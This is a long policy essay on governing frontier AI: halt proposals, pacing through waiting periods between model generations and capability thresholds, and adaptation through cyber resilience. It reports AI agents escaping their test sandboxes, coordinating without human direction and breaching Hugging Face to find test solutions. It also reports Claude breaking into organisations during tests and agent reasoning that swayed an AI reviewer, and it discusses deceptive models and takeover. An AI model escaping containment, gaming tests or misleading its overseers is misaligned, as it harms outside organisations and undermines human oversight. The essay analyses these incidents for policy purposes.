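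Plan A raises the opposite concern, that a halt will end too soon, and takes its examples from arms control. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last of them in 2023, and that treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years before the United States left. The two concerns are compatible, because a halt that has no good legal exit may still collapse in a political crisis.

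Plan A says that in the best versions of Plan S, governments would first stop making frontier models more capable, then spend several years planning, then resume. That is close to Plan A itself. The two plans differ more over what to build while waiting. Plan A allows new data centres, which would leave the world with more compute, and so a faster race, if the deal broke down. Its remedy is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". China would put its new data centres in Canada and America would put its own in Mongolia, where the rival could quickly move in, and each would destroy its chips before letting the other capture them. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, accepts that building so many data centres is a mistake if this threat is unreliable. It is hard to be confident that a government would destroy some of its most valuable property in the first hours of a crisis.

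### The power to enforce it

Blaze Media's opinion article *Bern notice* agrees that the dangers should be taken seriously, but raises the same concern as Le Pogam, that officials would use such power politically. The bill's criminal penalties add to this concern. Reason points out that they apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and the ban covers possession. Read literally, the ban could apply to someone who had downloaded an open-weight model that was good at hacking.

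The sponsors compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe, but nuclear weapons have few innocent uses, whereas the systems on the precursor list also do ordinary work. Plan A's supporters reply that racing ahead would concentrate power too, in the hands of whoever controlled the winning AI.

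The power needed to enforce a halt depends largely on how long it lasts. At first, inspectors need to watch a limited number of enormous data centres and a few chip factories. Once smaller machines can train dangerous models, inspectors would have to watch far more people. Alexander concedes that stopping chips and algorithms from improving altogether could take "authoritarian-seeming interventions", and treats this as a reason to finish within a few decades. The objection is therefore serious for a permanent halt but much weaker for a two-year one.

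### Would the bill outlaw today's AI?

Reason argues that the sponsors have already answered this question. They said in their press release that AI models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are on the list of precursors, so by that account nobody in the United States could lawfully possess the leading models now in use. The sponsors may intend this, given Casar's promise to halt dangerous capabilities immediately. If so, "pause" is a misleading word for a law that would take away products people already use.

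Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, objected in ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation* (2026) that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Semafor's answer, written about Plan A, is that current models could drive years of growth even if frontier development stopped today. That argument doesn't apply to a law that also bans existing models.

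Better drafting could fix much of this. Legislators could exempt models already on sale, for example, or say how large an acceleration of research counts as "greatly". In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought might win Republican support. The existing bill uses that term once and never defines it, so a new bill would have to specify how much AI may contribute to building its successor. It could hardly forbid all help, given how much code AI already writes. Amodei would draw the line at full recursive self-improvement, so he and Casar disagree here mainly about where the line should be.

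## The case for pacing

Amodei agrees with Casar that the law should limit recursive self-improvement, but he wants a limit that lets training continue. He came to this position recently. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that if one company held back, others would build the same thing nearly as fast. Authoritarian countries would carry on even if all the democracies held back, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. He saw room only for "a slight moderation", in which democracies denied autocracies advanced chips and used part of the resulting lead to build more carefully.

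By September he was asking the whole industry to slow down. He still worried about rivals, and in his later essays he still asks for chip controls. But he now thought the danger was closer, and much of the industry had moved in the same direction.

### How industry leaders came round

In June, Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" for slowing or even pausing AI. Scientific American reports that the company gave few specifics and pointed to arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. All the leading developers would have to take part, and they would need a credible way to show they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and society, told the magazine he did not think the proposal was "a genuine call to slow down".

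The attack on Hugging Face came the next month. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had given them fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents got out of their isolated test environment, coordinated with one another without human direction, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. The agents had concluded that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Avcioglu's (2026) *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* reports that they downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July and told the public two days later.

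Other developers then found similar, smaller cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and discovered that Claude had broken into three organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* lists further cases at Meta and Google. All of these happened during tests of hacking ability, so they are weak evidence about how models behave for ordinary customers. But they show that several leading companies could not reliably contain models in their own laboratories, where recursive self-improvement would take place. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it.

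On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's vice-president for AI safety. They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They said that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research.

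The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, if necessary, and many would not have signed a request to slow down at once. Danny Sawyer of Google said deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. According to a rough count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Musk's company was conspicuously missing.

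OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. On the day it appeared, Altman said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden around these new capability levels" (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). He presents pacing as a way to lengthen the adaptation window, while Amodei puts more weight on the time it would give developers to make the models safer.

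In September the pressure came from departing employees. Jon Benton had recently quit Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". On 9 September his colleague Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training new models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He wanted AI companies to coordinate and, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), was willing to consider "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

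Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time important staff who were still at Anthropic publicly agreed, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said that the company had no plan for aligning a superintelligence. Financial Express' *I resigned from Anthropic* (2026) also quotes him as saying that he thinks the risk from present models is low.

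Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* three days after Coxon resigned. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, Hassabis said the essay pointed towards the "right path forward", and Musk wrote, "Dario is right." These endorsements are striking because they came from the heads of competing companies, but they committed nobody to very much. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, though Altman promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI. That week, Musk repeated his own idea that competitors should review each other's models before release.

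### Evaluators inside the companies

In Amodei's September plan, frontier companies first let outside evaluators in, companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian countries. A company can take only the first step on its own. Some agreements between competitors may be illegal without government support, because competition law exists largely to stop rivals from jointly holding back their products.

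An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a company. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would report incidents, check whether the company follows the practices it claims to follow, and examine how it trains its models as well as test the finished ones. The rest of the plan depends on this oversight, because a company is unlikely to slow down for long if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same.

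The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why giving evaluators continuing access could help. OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, into its offices for a few days. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the company set the terms and limited METR's inquiry to the week of the attack, although the agents had been breaking into systems for two months. Evaluators who were already inside might have noticed the break-ins earlier, though they would have had no power to stop them.

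### A waiting period between generations

In November, Amodei proposed a five-part law that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to study a new model, and a chance to catch dangerous tendencies, before it helped build its successor. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which Amodei admits is much shorter than the one he wants in law.

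If a developer takes 120 days to build each model, and each finished model immediately starts helping with the next, the developer produces about three generations a year. With a 75-day wait, each generation takes 195 days, so the developer produces about 1.9 a year. The table also gives the figures for a developer that has become four times faster.

| Wait after each model | Generations a year if each takes 120 days to build | Generations a year if each takes 30 days to build |
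|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 12.2 |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 8.3 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 75 days | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 3.0 |

The wait matters more as AI speeds up its own development. A 75-day wait removes a little over a third of the generations at 120 days per model, and more than two-thirds at 30 days. However fast the developer becomes, it can't produce more than about five generations a year, because the waits alone would fill the year. The rule would therefore have much more effect in the runaway case that worries Amodei most than at the speed assumed in the first column.

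These figures overstate how much the rule slows development, because the older models keep working during the wait. If the previous model works half as fast as the new one would, it does in 75 days what the new model would do in 37.5. The new model then needs another 82.5 days to finish its successor, for a total of 157.5 days, or 2.3 generations a year.

The rule also does not limit how much better each generation is. If every model doubles capability on some scale, three generations a year multiply it by eight, and 1.9 generations multiply it by a little under four. But a developer that tripled capability each time could reach about eightfold growth without breaking the rule. A developer could also avoid the wait by training a series of models that are each only slightly better than the last, so that none counts as "much more capable". An agency could prevent this by adding up the gains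 since the last wait.

The exemption for safety work may be the hardest part to police. Someone who uses a new model to find out why a training run produced a deceptive model may also learn how to improve training in general. Embedded evaluators could look at what a company's models are doing, which is one reason to combine the two measures.

### Thresholds and a standards body

Amodei also proposes restrictions with no set end date, unlike a waiting period, which ends on a set date unless an agency extends it. Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". For example, if a company's model could escape from standard test environments, regulators might forbid the company to train a stronger one until it had shown that it could reliably detect such escapes. This example is hypothetical,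 because Amodei does not specify the thresholds. He would leave them to a qualified agency, according to the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI.

He prefers capability thresholds of this kind to limits on compute. A compute limit is easier to check, but better algorithms would weaken it, just as they would weaken the cap in MIRI's treaty. A capability threshold applies directly to the dangerous ability, however much compute was used to reach it.

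The other parts of his proposal would give regulators the information they need to apply a threshold. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. Government agencies or licensed testers would test its abilities in biology and hacking and check whether people might lose control of it. The law would cover only frontier companies, and states could set stricter rules.

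In July, Hassabis proposed a standards body that would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea. But testing before release would have missed the Hugging Face attack, because the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Amodei's proposal covers such models.

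They also differ over who should be in charge. On the same day as Amodei's November essay, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published a plan to limit superintelligence through standards that companies agree on among themselves, with no specific role for government. Amodei wants compliance to be mandatory because a single company that ignores voluntary standards could endanger the public.

### Pacing only when a threshold is passed

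Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, take the staff letter seriously but are not sure the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs. They find good evidence that AI is taking over AI research. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement in performance, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time achieved 23%. In a simple forecast by METR, AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But it is less clear how much this would speed up progress, because shortages of compute or data could hold it back, and each discovery could take more effort than the last.

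In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose preparing now to pace AI development later, if at all. The government would first specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that passed that threshold would face incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making further automation safer or helping people use existing AI. They want any measure to do little harm if the dangers never appear, and to avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.

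This approach gives up less than Amodei's plan if progress turns out to be slow, and it delays fewer benefits. The staff and computers that a company takes off risky research can still do useful work elsewhere. It would also address the danger of a company's internal models getting far ahead of anything the public can use, which a general slowdown might not address.

The main risk is that governments will recognise the threshold too late. Fist and Khan say that fast automated research could produce jumps as large as Mythos every week or even every day. At that pace, a government that needed three months to confirm that a company had crossed the threshold would be many jumps behind. Companies also hold much of the relevant information, which is why Fist and Khan recommend more disclosure about automated research and faster work on verification technology. The incentives would also have to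 be large, because a company that has just automated its research has more to gain than ever from continuing.

### Can anyone measure the frontier?

All of these rules require someone to judge how capable a model is, and the industry has no agreed scale. In November, OpenAI suggested a measure based on perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a common measure. Perplexity is useful for comparing general progress, but it does not show whether a model can break into a hospital's computers or deceive the people testing it.

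The rate of progress is also hard to measure. METR's finding that Anthropic had sped up applied to "well specified tasks", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Progress on these tasks may not carry over to messier ones. Outsiders cannot fully check the finding because Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons.

For some purposes, regulators do not need a general scale of capability. They can test a finished model for a particular dangerous ability and block its release if they find it. Blocking a dangerous model's training is much harder, because regulators would have to predict what the model will be able to do before it exists. The difficulty of enforcing a waiting period falls somewhere between the two. A legislator could avoid the argument over what counts as "much more capable" by applying the wait to every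 large new model, though this would delay some harmless ones.

### Would the rules have teeth?

Leading developers already test their models before release, so a law that only requires testing might change very little. Zvi Mowshowitz supports Amodei's proposals but doubts that they would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. He thinks any developer could write a risk report that satisfied the wording of a law and ignored its purpose. His example is Anthropic, which wrote one safety framework to comply with Californian law and treats another as the real one.

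Amodei argues that regulators should be able to block a model. That is a real penalty, but he has not said which test results would lead to it. Without such criteria, regulators would have to negotiate every decision to block with a company that had already spent a great deal on the model and knew far more about it than they did.

The testers also need reliable tools. METR used AI to help analyse what the OpenAI agents had done, and found that the agents' reasoning often swayed the AI. "It was very credulous," said Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist. If testers have to review the output of thousands of agents, they will probably depend on AI for much of the work.

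### Too weak, or too convenient

Casar replied to the November essay that "blog posts are nice" but laws are better, and he pointed to his own bill. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that safety experts also thought the proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. Amodei could not then refuse on the grounds that authoritarian states would develop advanced AI first. He would have to rely on the benefits of AI and on his belief that developers can build it safely, a belief Mowshowitz says he asserts without explaining.

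Whether pacing is too weak depends largely on the numbers that Amodei left out. If a threshold blocked all stronger models until researchers showed that those models were safe, and nobody could, the result would be a pause. If any plausible safety plan were enough, the threshold would hardly slow anyone down. Two people who both support "pacing" could therefore favor very different policies.

The opposite suspicion is that the leading companies want pacing so they can stay ahead. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, on the staff letter: "It is their company. They could just stop." The letter had already given the usual answer, that a company that stops alone falls behind its competitors. But Anthropic's conduct has added to the suspicion. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation,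 argues that Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight, whatever its essays propose. An Anthropic draft bill that became known in October would have overridden state laws on AI, but Amodei says in his November essay that states should be free to go further.

Amodei says that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Whether it would also protect the leader from competition depends on the design. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier. If the law worked the same way, a company 90 days behind could keep using its newest model while the leader waited 75 days, and the gap might shrink to as little as 15 days. If every frontier company had to wait after each new model, the gap would stay roughly the same, so a leader that only wanted to protect its position would ask for this version.

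## The case for adapting, and whether adaptation can keep up

Even if every frontier company waited between models, existing models would keep getting cheaper to copy. Bernardi and colleagues give this as the main reason to adapt by reducing the harm a capability does, as well as controlling who has it. They also argue that control hinders beneficial uses along with harmful ones. Removing a model's knowledge of virology makes it less useful to bioterrorists, but also to students and to scientists fighting disease. The better a society copes with misuse, the fewer beneficial uses it has to give up and the more open-weight models it can tolerate.

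Even so, their main worry about the paper was that readers would take it as a reason to neglect control, and they warned developers not to treat adaptation as permission for risky releases.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from a new capability to a disaster into five steps. Someone develops an AI system, it spreads to more users, somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm, that use does initial harm, and the harm leads to a wider impact. Control works on the first two steps, and adaptation works on the other three, with a different kind of measure for each. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or more costly, defence stops the use from doing the initial harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards.

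One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. Adaptation aims to reduce the harm without changing the AI available to the group. To avoid the attack, governments can agree to track and prosecute such groups across borders, and get better at detecting intruders in important networks. To defend against it, the grid's operators can use AI to find and patch their own weaknesses, and share what they learn about attackers. If the power fails anyway, hospitals need backup power, engineers need to have practised restarting the grid, and a compensation scheme can spread the losses.

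These measures multiply one another's effect, so together they can offset a large rise in attacks even if none works especially well. Suppose a country suffers 100 such attacks a year, and a tenth succeed at a cost of $50 million each, for a total of $500 million. If cheap AI quadruples the number of attacks, the total rises to $2 billion. If avoidance then deters a quarter of the attacks, defence halves the success rate and remedy cuts the cost of each success by a third, the total falls back to $500 million.

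Because AI keeps changing, society has to keep adapting. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which society assesses the risks, chooses responses, carries them out and measures whether they worked. They call the capacity to keep doing this "resilience". The cycle can be slow even when the facts are clear. Governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely known. But it can also start early, as when two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, began funding work to harden infrastructure before AI that finds software flaws was widely available.

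### The argument from slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most optimistic estimate of how long society has to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, because a better model changes little until people build products with it and organisations rearrange their work around those products. Factories gained little from electricity until owners redesigned whole plants around production lines, nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station. Similarly, 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

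They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators add further caution.

Software has changed much faster than factories did. AI took over most of the coding at major AI companies within about four years. The argument that AI spreads slowly is therefore more convincing for hospitals and most jobs than for programming, the field that matters most for hacking and recursive self-improvement.

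Attackers can use a new model without first reorganising a company, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). For misuse, they therefore rely on the balance between offence and defence rather than on slow adoption. For years, free tools have found software flaws at a scale no human could match. These became mainly defensive tools because defenders could use them too and had better access to their own systems. Still, in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds managed to bring down major shopping sites.

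Slow adoption of AI protects workers from sudden replacement, but it also delays defences and so may help attackers. A hospital that wants to defend itself with AI has to find money, staff and approval, while a criminal can start using a new model the day it becomes available.

The two authors have other reasons to prefer resilience. A request for a persuasive email does not reveal whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they would rather improve spam filters, browsers and staff training than rely on the model to refuse. Restricting access to models also creates a single point of failure, since one leak or one cheaper training method can defeat the restrictions. They sort resilience policies into four groups and regard three as useful whatever AI turns out to be. Those three include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and funding for research on risks. The fourth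 includes encouraging open-weight models, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. They cautiously recommend it anyway, unlike most supporters of control.

Governments have done little to build resilience, despite the case for it. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that this is because resilience needs laws, budgets and cooperation among many agencies, and the American government is bad at all of these. It is much easier for the government to order one AI company to withhold a model.

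### Resilience as a competitive advantage

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Brian Jackson (2026) argues that spending on resilience is worthwhile under competition, even though the same money could buy more chips. He compares building advanced AI to a sprint and using it to a marathon that begins at the sprint's finish line. The winner of the sprint collects the benefits over years, during which accidents, misuse and social disruption reduce them.

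Jackson expects many accidents. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some failures are inevitable in systems with many tightly connected parts, because nobody can foresee how small faults will combine. Companies are now adding unpredictable AI agents to such systems. In a survey Jackson cites, almost a quarter of companies using AI made at least moderate use of agents, but only a fifth had a mature way of governing them.

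A country that adopts advanced AI later could still come out ahead if it is better prepared. In a hypothetical case, one country starts using advanced AI two years before another, and each gains $100 billion a year from it. The leader loses $40 billion of that each year to accidents and disruption, while the follower loses $10 billion. Six years after the leader started, both have accumulated $360 billion, after which the follower is ahead.

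The leader could undo this by copying the follower's precautions. Its head start could also compound if each better AI helped it build the next, and then the follower might never catch up. Jackson considers futures between radical abundance and catastrophe, and his argument holds up within that range. It gives a government that cares only about winning a reason to invest in resilience, and it doesn't require rivals to agree to anything.

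### How long is the adaptation window?

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the adaptation window an "adaptation buffer". She argues that trying to keep a dangerous capability from terrorists forever would be ineffective and oppressive. If a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The computing power needed for a given AI task falls in a similar way, so a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a good laptop a couple of years later.

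She would use the delay to prepare, and sees two ways to lengthen it. Developers can put off making a capability widely available, or forecasters can see it coming sooner, so that people start preparing before it has fully arrived.

The usual measure of the window is how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the gap on 3 December at 93 days for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. The lag in hacking seems to be longer. Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, compared models on an index of cybersecurity tests and found that the best open one, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that result in October.

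The British government's AI Security Institute had measured a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The four-month figure came from single tasks and the seven-month figure from simulated attacks on whole networks. The institute and Epoch AI used different tests, so the October figure does not mean the gap had widened again.

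These numbers are only a rough guide to the time defenders have. Defenders can have longer, because companies often hold a model back for a while before selling it, and because few people own the hardware to run the largest open models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that one recommended set-up for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 AI chips. But criminals can rent chips, and they can also get round the safeguards on a closed model, in which case defenders have only until the model goes on sale.

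Threats also keep growing while people prepare. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, measures a model's hacking ability by how long a human would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. That length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At that rate, when an open model matches the best closed models of six and a half months earlier, the newest closed models can complete tasks about 2.2 times as long. Defenders with access to those newer models keep an advantage, but criminals will have the same capabilities about six months later.

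### Project Glasswing as a test

Project Glasswing, which began in April, was an attempt to use the time before open models matched Claude Mythos Preview. If Barry's lag applies, they would have caught up in October or November, giving defenders about half a year.

By late May, about seven weeks in, maintainers had patched 75 of the roughly 530 flaws reported to them. At that average pace, fixing them all would have taken about eleven months, nearly twice the length of the window. Maintainers may have sped up later, but a model better at finding flaws would only have added to their backlog.

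A patch also helps attackers, because it shows them the flaw it fixes. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 used patches that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. In July, WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites, published an emergency patch, and attackers were using the flaw about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). So defenders may have months before a hacking ability spreads, but once a patch is public they may have only hours to install it.

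Large companies such as Apple and Microsoft, both Glasswing partners, can send updates straight to their customers' devices. Schools, hospitals and small government agencies often run old software and have nobody to maintain it. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing "important but insufficient" for this reason, and want the same kind of testing for organisations that cannot afford it.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

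PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites. On 21 October its developers patched two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. According to @IT's Japanese account, *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる*, a developer working for the project had noticed the underlying problem long before, in 2024. Nobody knew of a way to exploit it, every proposed fix had drawbacks, and the work stalled.

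Then, on 11 August 2026, the security company Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently pointed to the same cause on the same day. Calif had used AI tools, though a human chose where to look. A researcher at Wiz, another security company, said the bug had gone unfixed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". This is a hard problem for adaptation because old software is full of defects that people have sensibly left alone because they were too difficult to exploit, and better AI can make fixing them urgent.

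The developers had 71 days to prepare in secret, but the secrecy failed at the end. Two days before the planned release, the flaws' reference numbers leaked onto internet forums, so the developers brought the release forward by a day. Calif accidentally published a video of its attack. Chainguard, a software supplier that had received the patch early, released corrected software more than six hours before the agreed time, which gave attackers a chance to study the fix before most people could install it.

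Some defences were ready anyway. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, switched on protection about nine hours before the official announcement, including for non-paying customers. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, Cloudflare's chief executive counted tens of thousands of attempted attacks in the first 45 minutes and later spoke of millions. Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution.

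So far the damage looks small. About three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins. In the worst case known by 19 November, hackers with suspected links to China breached a network affiliated with the American government. More than half of the roughly 50 million exposed servers were still unpatched on that date, according to Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026).

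The weeks of notice let Cloudflare and others protect servers whose owners had done nothing, which is some evidence that adaptation can work. But some of ITPro's experts think the threat was overblown, because the attack is much harder to carry out on a live website than in a demonstration. If they are right, the defences were not fully tested, and with so many servers unpatched, an easier flaw could do far more harm.

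The people responsible for the fix were understaffed. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, had one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. Nearly 73% of PHP installations were running versions that the developers no longer support. In both the Glasswing and PHP cases, adaptation was quick where one organisation could protect millions of others at once, but slow where every owner had to act. Governments could speed up adaptation fairly cheaply by paying to maintain widely used software and for filters that work even when owners do nothing.

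### What adaptation needs

Adaptation needs enough warning to prepare, first failures that people can survive and learn from, and defences that can beat the threat. Hacking mostly meets these conditions, at least for software that somebody maintains, but some other risks do not.

| Risk | Is there warning? | Can society survive the first failures? | Can defences win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted hacking | Usually some months | Usually, though attacks on hospitals or power grids can kill | Yes for maintained software, doubtful for abandoned systems |
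| Election manipulation | Yes | Yes, and in extreme cases a country can rerun the vote | Partly, since lost trust is hard to restore |
| Mass job losses | Probably, if companies adopt AI slowly | Yes, with income support | Largely, because money can make up for much of the harm |
| Engineered pandemics | Some, from tests of how much models help novices | Perhaps not without enormous loss of life | Uncertain, and the defences take a long time to build |
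| AI takeover | Perhaps none | No, if the takeover succeeds | Unknown |

Adaptation may be best suited to job losses, because they depend on whole organisations adopting AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slow. Bernardi and colleagues note that compensation could leave displaced workers better off financially than before. They also warn that a sudden shock could cause unrest that is much harder to address than the early stages of automation, so governments would be wise to arrange support in advance.

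Pandemics are harder to adapt to. Toner thought the window for adapting to them had already opened when OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. Kapoor and Narayanan reply, in effect, that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill that no chatbot can supply. Both sides conclude that governments should screen orders for synthetic DNA and make dangerous materials harder to get. Toner would also stockpile protective equipment and invest in vaccines that work against many pathogens. But nobody can patch people's immune systems overnight, and one successful attack could kill millions. A 5% failure rate was good enough in the earlier arithmetic because each success cost $33 million, but it would not be good enough here. This strengthens the case for controlling access to the most dangerous biological capabilities,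 even if the controls last only a few years.

An AI takeover may leave no window for adapting. With misuse, the window is the time a capability takes to reach the people who would misuse it. A model that escapes from its developer can do harm before anyone else has it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Toner says her argument does not cover this risk, because people have no experience of machines more capable than themselves.

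Narayanan and Kapoor think adaptation covers catastrophic misalignment reasonably well. They call it a speculative risk and expect any system that misreads its instructions to fail in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. They also argue that the defences that keep out human hackers would help against a rogue AI. The attack on Hugging Face supports the argument about defences, since stronger ordinary security might have stopped the agents, and Hugging Face survived. It weakens the argument about minor jobs, because the agents broke into systems that nobody had trusted them with. And if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a clever system would behave well until people could no longer stop it, good conduct in minor jobs would be little evidence that it was safe to trust with important ones.

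### Buying time with control

Even the strongest supporters of adaptation accept some control. Toner favours delaying the spread of new capabilities for a while. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access may help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders more time. They object to indefinite restrictions, which would have to become more intrusive as training got cheaper.

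Controls such as guarding weights, blocking distillation and selling a model to defenders first lengthen the window. Pacing can reduce how much there is to adapt to, but it does not necessarily lengthen the window, because open-weight developers may keep catching up while the leaders wait. At the rate Lyptus Research measured, hacking ability at the frontier would grow a little over twofold during a window of six and a half months. If it doubled twice as fast, every 2.85 months, it would grow nearly fivefold. Toner says she does not "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, together with economic and political turmoil.

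Control can also get in the way of adaptation. When Hugging Face came under attack, it tried to get help from closed frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the work looked like hacking. It defended itself with GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Anthropic later began letting security professionals apply for versions with fewer filters. This is a sensible response, but its usefulness depends on who gets approved and how quickly. A bank's security team can prove its credentials in advance, but a part-time PHP contractor or the only technician at a rural hospital may not think of applying until an attack has begun.

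## Does competition push developers to take more risk?

How careful a developer can be depends partly on its rivals. Suppose developers A and B can each be fast or careful, where being careful means testing a model at length and holding it back if it fails. The payoffs below create a prisoner's dilemma. Each pair of numbers gives the outcome's value to A, then to B.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
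|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A is fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

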